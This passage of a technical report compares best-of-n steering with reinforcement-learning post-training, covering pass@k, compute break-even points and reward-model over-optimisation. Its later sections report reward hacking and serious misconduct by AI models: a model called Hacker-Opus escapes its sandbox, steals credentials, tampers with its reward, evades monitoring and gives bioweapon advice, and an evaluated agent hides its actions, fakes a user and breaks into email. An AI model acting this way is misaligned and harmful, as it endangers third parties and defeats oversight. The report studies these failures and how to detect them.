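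They trace the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so further updates on that problem can't improve pass@256, but they can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, single-answer accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

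When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, but their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes it less likely and leaves more probability for alternatives. A refined version, which concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, raised single-answer accuracy on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at 78.5%. Standard GRPO reached 39.6% with one answer, so preserving coverage lowered single-answer accuracy by about 2.5 points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes that sharpening helps on easy problems, but that problems at the edge of the model's ability need more varied attempts.

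Results may differ for agents, because a search result can give the model information that resampling cannot. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to search for documents. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the first, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions lowered it to 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. However, the agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had no effect. The advantage of GRPO over supervised fine-tuning is better supported, because the GRPO model solved nine of the ten questions that only one of the two trained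 models solved.

### What a pass@k curve can show

Pass@k can't prove that a problem is beyond a model. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a given test. Some problems that seem to become solvable or unsolvable during training will therefore have changed category by luck.

Correct guesses can also inflate pass@k. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and four of six for the trained model. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the sample is tiny. Coding problems with thorough tests give more reliable results at large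 k, because a program rarely passes every test by accident.

Small benchmarks also add noise. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised single-answer accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-question test, that drop in pass@64 would be a difference of one question.

How much a crossover matters in practice depends on whether users have a reliable way to check answers. A programmer with good unit tests can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes, so pass@256 is the relevant measure. For someone who asks for a single answer and can't check it, the relevant measure is pass@1. The base model's rare successes are no use to that person, and a trained model may still be much better even if it has lost some coverage.

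## Working out which approach costs less compute

A developer pays for training once, while steering adds a cost to every answer. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how many answers the system will produce. If both approaches give equally good answers, training pays for itself after

(training cost) / (extra steering cost per answer)

answers. The condition about quality is easy to forget. In the WebGPT experiments, best-of-64 improved the answers more than reinforcement learning did, so a comparison of costs alone would have been misleading. A fairer method is to find the smallest number of drafts that matches the trained model's quality, and then work out the cost of that many drafts.

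### A worked example

Researchers usually count compute in arithmetic operations. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximations that running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token and training it takes about 6. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 7 × 10¹² operations to write a 500-token answer.

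Suppose the steering method is best-of-16, with a reward model as large as the language model. Writing a draft and scoring it each take 7 × 10¹² operations, so 16 drafts take 16 × 2 × 7 × 10¹², or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is 2.17 × 10¹⁴ more than a single unscored answer takes.

Suppose that training samples 8 answers to each of 100,000 prompts, for a total of 400 million tokens. Each token takes about 12 operations per parameter: 2 to sample it, 2 for the reward model, 2 to compute the original model's probability for the KL penalty, and 6 for the update. The total is about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so training uses less compute than steering only after about 155,000 answers. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would reach that point in just over two weeks, but someone with only 5,000 documents to summarise would use less compute by steering.

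Model size and answer length cancel out if the reward model is as large as the language model and answers are equally long in training and in use. With P prompts, K answers to each and n drafts when steering, the break-even point is 6PK/(2n − 1). The other assumptions affect this result more than the ones about size and length.

| Change to the example | Answers needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 155,000 |
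| Best-of-4 instead of best-of-16 | 686,000 |
| Best-of-64 instead of best-of-16 | 38,000 |
| A nearly free automatic check instead of a reward model | 267,000 |
| Ten full training runs to find settings that work | 1,550,000 |

Power sampling multiplied the number of tokens by 8.84, and its extra compute would equal the original training compute after about 610,000 answers. Test-time training is an extreme case because TTT-Discover's cost of about $500 per problem has to be worth it for that problem alone.

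The example leaves out human labelling and prompt processing. Both approaches need about the same number of human labels because they use the same reward model, but developers who collect new comparisons during training need more. Long prompts favour steering because a server can process a prompt once and use the result for all 16 drafts, while a training update usually processes it again for every answer. A 1,000-token prompt would move the break-even point to roughly 200,000 or 350,000 answers, depending on whether the reward model can also avoid reprocessing the prompt.

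The number of operations is also a poor guide to waiting time. Best-of-16 can write its drafts in parallel, so a user with enough hardware waits little longer than for one draft. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of spending more compute on a post-trained 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Letting the model reason for longer used fewer tokens, but voting over parallel answers could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

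### What the training budget buys

In the example, updates take half of the training compute, and sampling and scoring take most of the rest. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for GRPO, using instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics with LoRA. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their compute on updates when the reward came from simple rules, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter reward model graded each step of the reasoning.

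The operation counts alone almost reproduce these figures, so the figures are little evidence that the two kinds of reward call for different training recipes. Wilhelm and Kao count a LoRA update at a little over 85% of a full one, or about 5.1 operations per parameter. Sampling takes 2 operations per parameter, so the update's share of the total is 5.1/7.1, or 72%. The larger reward model adds 4.7 operations for each parameter of the language model, which lowers the share to 43%. Wilhelm and Kao acknowledge that the lower share doesn't mean training with such a reward model needs less learning.

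For the same total compute, the compute-intensive reward model brought little benefit. The best run with it answered 71.4% of 500 test questions correctly, three questions more than the best run with a pass-or-fail reward, which scored 70.8%. By Wilhelm and Kao's count, LoRA would cut the training compute in the worked example by less than a tenth, because the gradient still has to pass through the frozen weights.

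### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can also use best-of-n during training and ordinary sampling afterwards, as Gui and colleagues did when they trained a model to imitate best-of-8. Two other methods come closer to ordinary RLHF.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) run PPO with ln Q as the reward, where Q is the share of the frozen model's answers that score lower than the answer being rewarded. They estimate Q before training by sampling answers to each prompt. As explained earlier, this reward makes best-of-n the optimum. Because n only sets the strength of the KL penalty, training a model to imitate best-of-100 takes no more compute than training it to imitate best-of-4.

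The test used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts through supervised fine-tuning. A larger reward model, which played no part in training, judged the summaries, and no people did. Real best-of-100 did best at every sampling temperature. The imitation came closest to it and clearly beat ordinary PPO at low temperatures, but was about level with PPO at high ones. The imitation therefore loses some quality but needs only one draft instead of 100.

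Estimating Q can itself take a lot of compute. Amini and colleagues got competitive results from 32 samples per prompt, which took 10 minutes on one processor. In the 7-billion-parameter example, writing and scoring 32 samples for each of 100,000 prompts would take 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than the training run itself. The break-even point against best-of-16 would rise to about 360,000 answers.

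Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, avoid this cost by imitating best-of-2 repeatedly. Choosing the better of two best-of-2 winners is the same as choosing the best of four drafts, so each round of perfect imitation doubles n, and ten rounds would reach best-of-1,024. For each prompt, the practical version of the method does the following:

1. Draw two answers from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights, and one from the current model.
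2. Train the current model to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers.
3. Penalise the current model's own answer by ln 16, or about 2.8, if it scores below both anchor answers. Otherwise leave its reward at zero.
4. Move the anchor slightly towards the current model.

The ln 16 penalty stands in for ln Q. A typical answer, with Q = 0.5, scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5. The method also penalises the model for moving too far from the anchor.

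Sessa and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma 7B and compared BOND with a standard RLHF algorithm. BOND scored 54.2 against 45.4 on GSM8K and 31.2 against 26.6 on GPQA, but gained only about one point on two other benchmarks. Another language model compared both methods' answers with those of rival chat models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and BOND led standard RLHF by at most 0.03.

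These figures come from each method's best checkpoint. They don't include best-of-n itself, so they show that BOND is a good way to train but not how much of best-of-n's quality it keeps. Since n grows as long as training continues, the developer still has to decide when to stop.

### How far extra inference can replace a larger model

The break-even rule assumes that the two approaches produce results of equal quality. Snell and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how well extra inference compute substitutes for training compute, but they compared it with pretraining a larger model rather than with RLHF.

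Suppose a model took X operations to pretrain and will use Y operations for all its future answers. A model M times as large, trained on the same text, would cost M(X + Y). Someone who keeps the small model and spends the difference on inference can multiply its inference budget by

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate for each token of pretraining text. The 3 appears because training takes three times as many operations per token as generation. Snell and colleagues compared a small PaLM 2 model with one about 14 times as large, for three values of R.

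| R | Increase in the small model's inference budget |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model with extra inference usually did better on easy and medium mathematics problems or when R was low, while the larger model usually did better on hard problems or when R was high. R matters for the same reason as in the break-even rule, because heavy use spreads the compute used to train better weights over more answers. Difficulty matters because the small model almost never solved the hardest problems, so extra attempts helped very little.

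Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned one of the small models to revise its own answers and trained a scorer to guide search with the other. The larger model gave a single answer with no search. They also chose the search method according to each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem to estimate, and did not count that compute in the comparison. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an even more lopsided result, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. It also found that the best way to use extra compute depended on the model, the scorer and the problem's difficulty, so the amount of extra compute needed to match a larger model probably varies too.

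### Splitting a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured a different exchange. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. Chess made it affordable to try 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved in one attempt roughly followed the formula

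score = f(L) + g · log₁₀(C/C₀).

Here L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. A lower loss gives a higher f. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it was larger for models that had seen more games. Good pretraining therefore raised the score and made reinforcement learning more productive.

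The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. The exact percentages may not hold for much larger models, and the formula only describes training while performance is still far below its maximum.

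Most people choosing between steering and training start from a model that someone else pretrained, so they can't adjust this split. The results for pass@16 are more relevant to them. Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but except in the smallest model it barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made some very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

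A user who can reliably check 16 attempts would therefore have gained little accuracy from the reinforcement learning. The training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to get a good result, and the break-even rule measures that saving.

### Training that makes longer answers worthwhile

Training can replace computation at the time of use, but it can also make that computation more valuable. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 learned to do this through RLVR. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, yet the model learned to write out steps, backtrack and correct itself. Users can now often choose how much of this reasoning a model does. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, had five or six effort settings each.

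OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored higher on competition mathematics with more reinforcement learning and also with more computation per question, according to a chart reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies the same interaction in a simple mathematical model that divides a fixed budget between training examples and attempts at the problem. If training also makes each extra attempt more useful, the best split puts more into training than it would if this effect were ignored. The adjustment disappears once further training no longer changes the value of an attempt.

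Longer answers from the trained model also raise the break-even point. Suppose the trained model in the worked example writes 5,000 tokens instead of 500, both in training and in use. Training then takes ten times as much compute, and each answer saves only 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations compared with best-of-16 from the original model, so the break-even point rises from 155,000 to about 2.2 million answers. If the trained model's answers are longer than 16,000 tokens, each one takes more compute than best-of-16, so training never saves compute and can be worthwhile only if the answers are better.

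### Spending more than the model used in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two ways that more computation can improve a model's results. In the first, results improve only up to the amount of computation the model used per task during training. In the second, which he calls compute extrapolation, they keep improving beyond that amount. For example, a model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens could benefit from a million only in the second case.

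Tillman sets the boundary at N, the amount of compute for which 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used N or less. One unusually long training task shouldn't move the boundary, because a model learns little from a single example. He suggests measuring a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. If N corresponds to 100,000 tokens and the ceiling is 20, using more than 2 million tokens brings no further improvement. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the trend below N would predict. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points below N, but the first one above it adds only 6, the slope there is 0.6.

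Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were limited to the range they had seen in training. He thinks developers began to get past this limit only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects the ceiling to be extremely high in many cases, if there is one. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know how much compute a model used per task in training.

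The distinction applies to ways of using compute that a model learns, such as writing longer reasoning or coordinating several agents. Best-of-n and voting work from outside the model, so training sets no such boundary for them. Coverage and the accuracy of the scorer limit them instead. If a trained model does extrapolate, a user can get better results on a hard task by paying for more inference rather than another training run. A test with a small budget may also greatly understate what such a model can do, which is why Tillman expects compute extrapolation to make it much harder to test models for dangerous capabilities.

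Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that developers can spread training costs over all later use, while spending on inference can grow only until the system is too expensive to be useful. It compares the inference cost with what a person would charge for the same task. By that measure, $50 of inference is cheap for a week of engineering work but not for a ten-minute job.

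## Checking whether the score is being exploited

Extra compute, whether a developer uses it for drafts or for training, helps only while higher scores mean better answers. Every scorer makes mistakes, and a system that searches hard for high scores will eventually find answers that score well because of those mistakes. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving. Researchers also call this reward hacking, especially when a model earns its reward by cheating. Freezing the language model's weights does not prevent over-optimisation, because the mistakes are in the scorer.

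### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had improved.

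Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both started from the same version of GPT-3, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison is fair. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
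- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data, with different values for each method. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the shapes of both curves with invented constants (α = 1 for best-of-n, α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β = 0.25 for both).

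| KL divergence (nats) | Drafts needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Such a table does not show that reinforcement learning is safer at 16 nats, because KL divergence grows at very different rates in the two methods. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the score. If a model starts opening its answers with a different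 greeting, the divergence rises even if the greeting affects neither reward model's score.

Gao and colleagues found that the methods look much more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. Best-of-n keeps the weights frozen, but it still over-optimised in this experiment.

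### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues discuss four ways a proxy can mislead. The first is random noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise that varies just as much, about half of any apparent improvement is noise. The real gains are then smaller than they look, but in the simple cases they analyse, noise never makes the true score fall. They expect a similar effect in the second case, where the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Third, the proxy may have learned a rule that fails on unusual answers. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. They think such failures cause most of the decline in the true score. Finally, a language model could actively manipulate the proxy, but they thought their models were too weak to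 do this.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and did not raise that score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

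*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how hard one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. The frozen model was the post-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gold model had 70 billion parameters, and there were up to 300,000 comparisons. According to the paper's theory, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons therefore justify roughly ten times as many drafts. The benefit is modest, because the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of that logarithm.

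This formula fitted the experiments well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that select or reweight a frozen model's answers, so the formula may not apply to training.

### How best-of-n magnifies rare mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be dangerous to optimise against. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. A single draft has a 0.01% chance of being the worthless answer, but the chance of returning it rises to about 1% with best-of-100, 10% with best-of-1,000 and 63% with best-of-10,000.

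Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. Leaving out constant factors, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of a good comparison model by at most

R · C · ln(R/ε) / n + ε√n.

R is the highest possible reward, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the frozen model's own answers, and C measures how rarely the frozen model writes answers like the comparison model's. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more drafts are more likely to include a good one. The second term grows, because more drafts are also more likely to include one the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

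The underlying difficulty is that n does two jobs. It sets how widely the system searches and also how much it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues' alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the two by aiming at the distribution

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets the amount of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum if the penalty is the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. An answer's weight now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially. In the four-answer example with β = 1, λ is −0.25 and D's probability rises from 5% to 16%, compared with 29% in the tilted distribution.

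The algorithm uses a batch of drafts to estimate λ, then accepts each draft with probability proportional to its weight and returns the first accepted draft. Drawing more drafts brings the output closer to this target but does not make the target more extreme.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, using the post-trained model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 drafts per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unsteered model.

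| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but brought no benefit with the two strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but not the best n. Soft best-of-n is a simpler way to be cautious. It picks a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

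### Choosing n before quality declines

One can also keep ordinary best-of-n and stop at the right n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly general conditions the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, the best n is at its only peak.

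Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a trusted score. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u and estimates the average true quality q(u) at each percentile. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

∫ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1,

and HedgeTune finds the n at which this stops increasing. For example, suppose that quality equals the percentile, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. A single draft has an average quality of 0.49. Best-of-10 is close to the peak, at 0.81, while best-of-64 drops to 0.51 and best-of-256 to 0.08.

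Khalaf and colleagues tested this on a supervised fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, again using a larger reward model as the gold model, whose scores were treated as true. They could find the peak when there was one. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model throughout, and the best choice then was not to steer at all. The main drawback is having to collect the trusted scores, although this only has to happen once. Using a single n for every prompt is also a compromise, since the reward model may be reliable on some prompts and poor on others.

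### Expected quality or win rate

Huang and colleagues conclude that even with the best n, best-of-n can do worse than pessimism. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that this depends on the measure of success. They use the win rate against an ordinary draft instead of the expected true reward that Huang and colleagues use. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary drafts in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and pessimism can do much worse.

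The two results are compatible. The examples where best-of-n does badly on expected reward involve rare answers whose true reward is very different from their score. These answers can change the average a lot, but each counts as only one loss in the win rate.

Win rate is a sensible measure when people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much, as with two drafts of a letter. Expected quality is better when the size of a mistake matters, for example in money lost or harm done. A method that improves the outcome by 1 point 99% of the time and loses 200 points the other 1% has a 99% win rate but lowers the outcome by about 1 point on average. For pass-or-fail tasks, the two measures agree, which may be why best-of-n did about as well as pessimism on GSM8K when the reward model was good.

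Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n still over-optimises if n is too large. They propose drawing n drafts and returning a random one from the top 1/M, which is in effect a quantilizer. Increasing n then makes the cut-off more precise without making the selection more extreme. In the example where the top 1% of answers are worthless, choosing from the top 10% gives an average quality of about 0.85, however many drafts the user takes.

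### Feedback loops around a frozen model

A frozen model can also exploit a scorer by revising its work. In self-refinement, one language model writes an answer, another grades it, and the first uses the feedback to write a new version. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes how the grader's scores can keep rising while the quality users perceive stays flat or falls. The paper calls this in-context reward hacking and reports less of it with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Both are post-trained models.

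These models are old, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued. A stronger model may be better at grading but also better at finding a grader's weaknesses. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning in context, where a model learns from rewards shown in its prompt, can make honest models hack their reward. The search programs described earlier carry the same risk, since later programs can inherit an exploit from the ones they build on.

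In a frozen system, though, a person can look for the exploit in the prompt, the notes or the saved programs, and delete it.

### When training makes an exploit a habit

Training makes any behaviour that earns reward more likely, including cheating. A model that cheats occasionally at first can end up cheating routinely. It may then also cheat on prompts outside the training set, even when there is no score to gain.

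A model that learns to exploit the score can also generalise to much worse behaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production training environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to see what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked to prevent and detect reward hacking in its normal training. The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat on these tasks.

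They then tested Hacker-Opus in simulations based on recent cybersecurity incidents. It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons.

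Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. This is strong evidence that the training caused the behaviour, although it doesn't show how often ordinary training would cause it. The environments were chosen because they were hackable, and the attacks took place in simulations. The researchers conclude only tentatively that reward hacking contributed to the real incidents.

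Hacker-Opus also seemed to misbehave only when there was a clear grader and a way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. A model like this can pass most ordinary safety tests, which makes the problem harder to detect.

Freezing the weights gives some protection against exploitation of the score. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so if the original model almost never attacks other systems, best-of-n with a moderate n will rarely produce an attack. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it can reinforce the first small cheats and then build on them. But the protection depends on the frozen model, and best-of-n from Hacker-Opus would start with one that had already learned to cheat.

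Qi, Wright and colleagues recommend testing training environments for exploits, monitoring the model's behaviour during training, and using inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. In an example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on tests, with prompts that requested the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. A likely explanation is that the model learned to follow the request rather than to cheat without being asked. Because the example used demonstrations, it doesn't by itself show that the method works as well in reinforcement learning.

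In an assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests specifically for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It is also fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, but says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

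### How to check a system

The same four steps work for a frozen model and for a trained one:

1. **Hold out a second scorer.** The system must never optimise against it. Human ratings of a few hundred answers are best if people can judge the task. Otherwise, use hidden unit tests or a stronger reward model trained on different data. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may share the same mistakes.
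2. **Plot both scores as optimisation increases.** For best-of-n, try values of n such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For training, test checkpoints saved at regular intervals, and include the starting model. Over-optimisation has begun if the first score is still rising while the second is falling. To compare steering with training, match them on the first score rather than on KL divergence.
3. **Read the top-scoring answers.** Begin with those on which the two scorers disagree most. Look for padding, flattery, code written only to pass the tests, and attempts to interfere with the grader. Read the trained model's intermediate steps too, and test it on new tasks both with and without a visible grader.
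4. **Stop near the peak of the second score.** Then check the chosen n or checkpoint on new prompts. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, and choosing repeatedly by the second score turns it into another target.

For best-of-n, step 2 doesn't need a new set of drafts for each n. Draw N drafts once, rank them from lowest to highest by the first score, and give the draft in position i the weight

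C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that the draft would win if one picked n of the N drafts at random. The weighted average of the second score is then an unbiased estimate of the quality of best-of-n. With four drafts and n = 2, for example, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

If a trained model turns out to use an exploit, the developer can correct the scorer and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared. It therefore helps to save checkpoints often and run these checks during training as well as at the end.

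## Testing whether the system pursues its goal robustly

A system that never exploits its score may still stop pursuing its goal when conditions change. Suppose a travel company wants an agent to book the cheapest suitable flight. The agent may do this in a demonstration. It may also keep to the goal when an airline's website promotes an upgrade or has an unfamiliar layout. It may even favour cheap flights when nobody has mentioned price, because training has put that preference into its weights.

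Each of these properties needs its own test. A single run shows only that the agent can reach the goal. Testing whether it keeps to the goal requires adding distractions and changing the setting. Testing whether the goal is in the weights requires removing it from the prompt and switching off any scoring or selection. A frozen model should then return to its original behaviour, while a trained model may keep pursuing the goal.

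A system can also be persistent without having the goal in its weights. The search programs built around frozen models are an example.

### Why persistence can be harmful

The value of persistence depends on the goal and the means used to reach it. An agent that insists on the cheapest ticket serves a customer badly if they need a refundable one.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, described a much more serious version of this problem in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals when people can no longer stop them. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), part of the concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, added that producing answers people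 like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its assigned challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done, invented a user to support its request and broke into a maintainer's email. This agent would have scored highly on a test that rewarded only persistence. It was post-trained and had its task in the prompt, so the incident doesn't show how much of its persistence came from training.

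In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence. These are one expert's judgements about AI development as a whole. They are a reason to worry about training on flawed scores, but they don't show that steering a frozen model would be safe.

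### Whether training turns a predictor into an agent

Alignment researchers have long argued about whether RLHF produces a different kind of system from conditioning, where a model predicts text under some assumption. One way to condition a model is to collect human ratings, put each rating at the start of the text it rates, and train the model to predict the combined text. If a user then starts a prompt with a high rating, the model continues with the sort of text that usually gets one.

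This method updates the weights, but only to improve prediction. By Bayes' rule, its target is

p(y | high rating) = p(y) · p(high rating | y) / p(high rating).

This distribution equals the tilted distribution if the reward is β times the logarithm of the chance of a high rating. The dispute is therefore about what the network learns while training toward the target, and how it behaves elsewhere.

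Those who favour conditioning say that RLHF trains an agent whose environment is text and which learns to choose words that lead to high-scoring outcomes. A conditioned model, they say, remains a simulator that can imitate many kinds of writer, and they expect its output to stay more varied. They also point out that conditioning can target a rating that people often get, rather than the highest possible score, which leaves less room to exploit the raters' mistakes.

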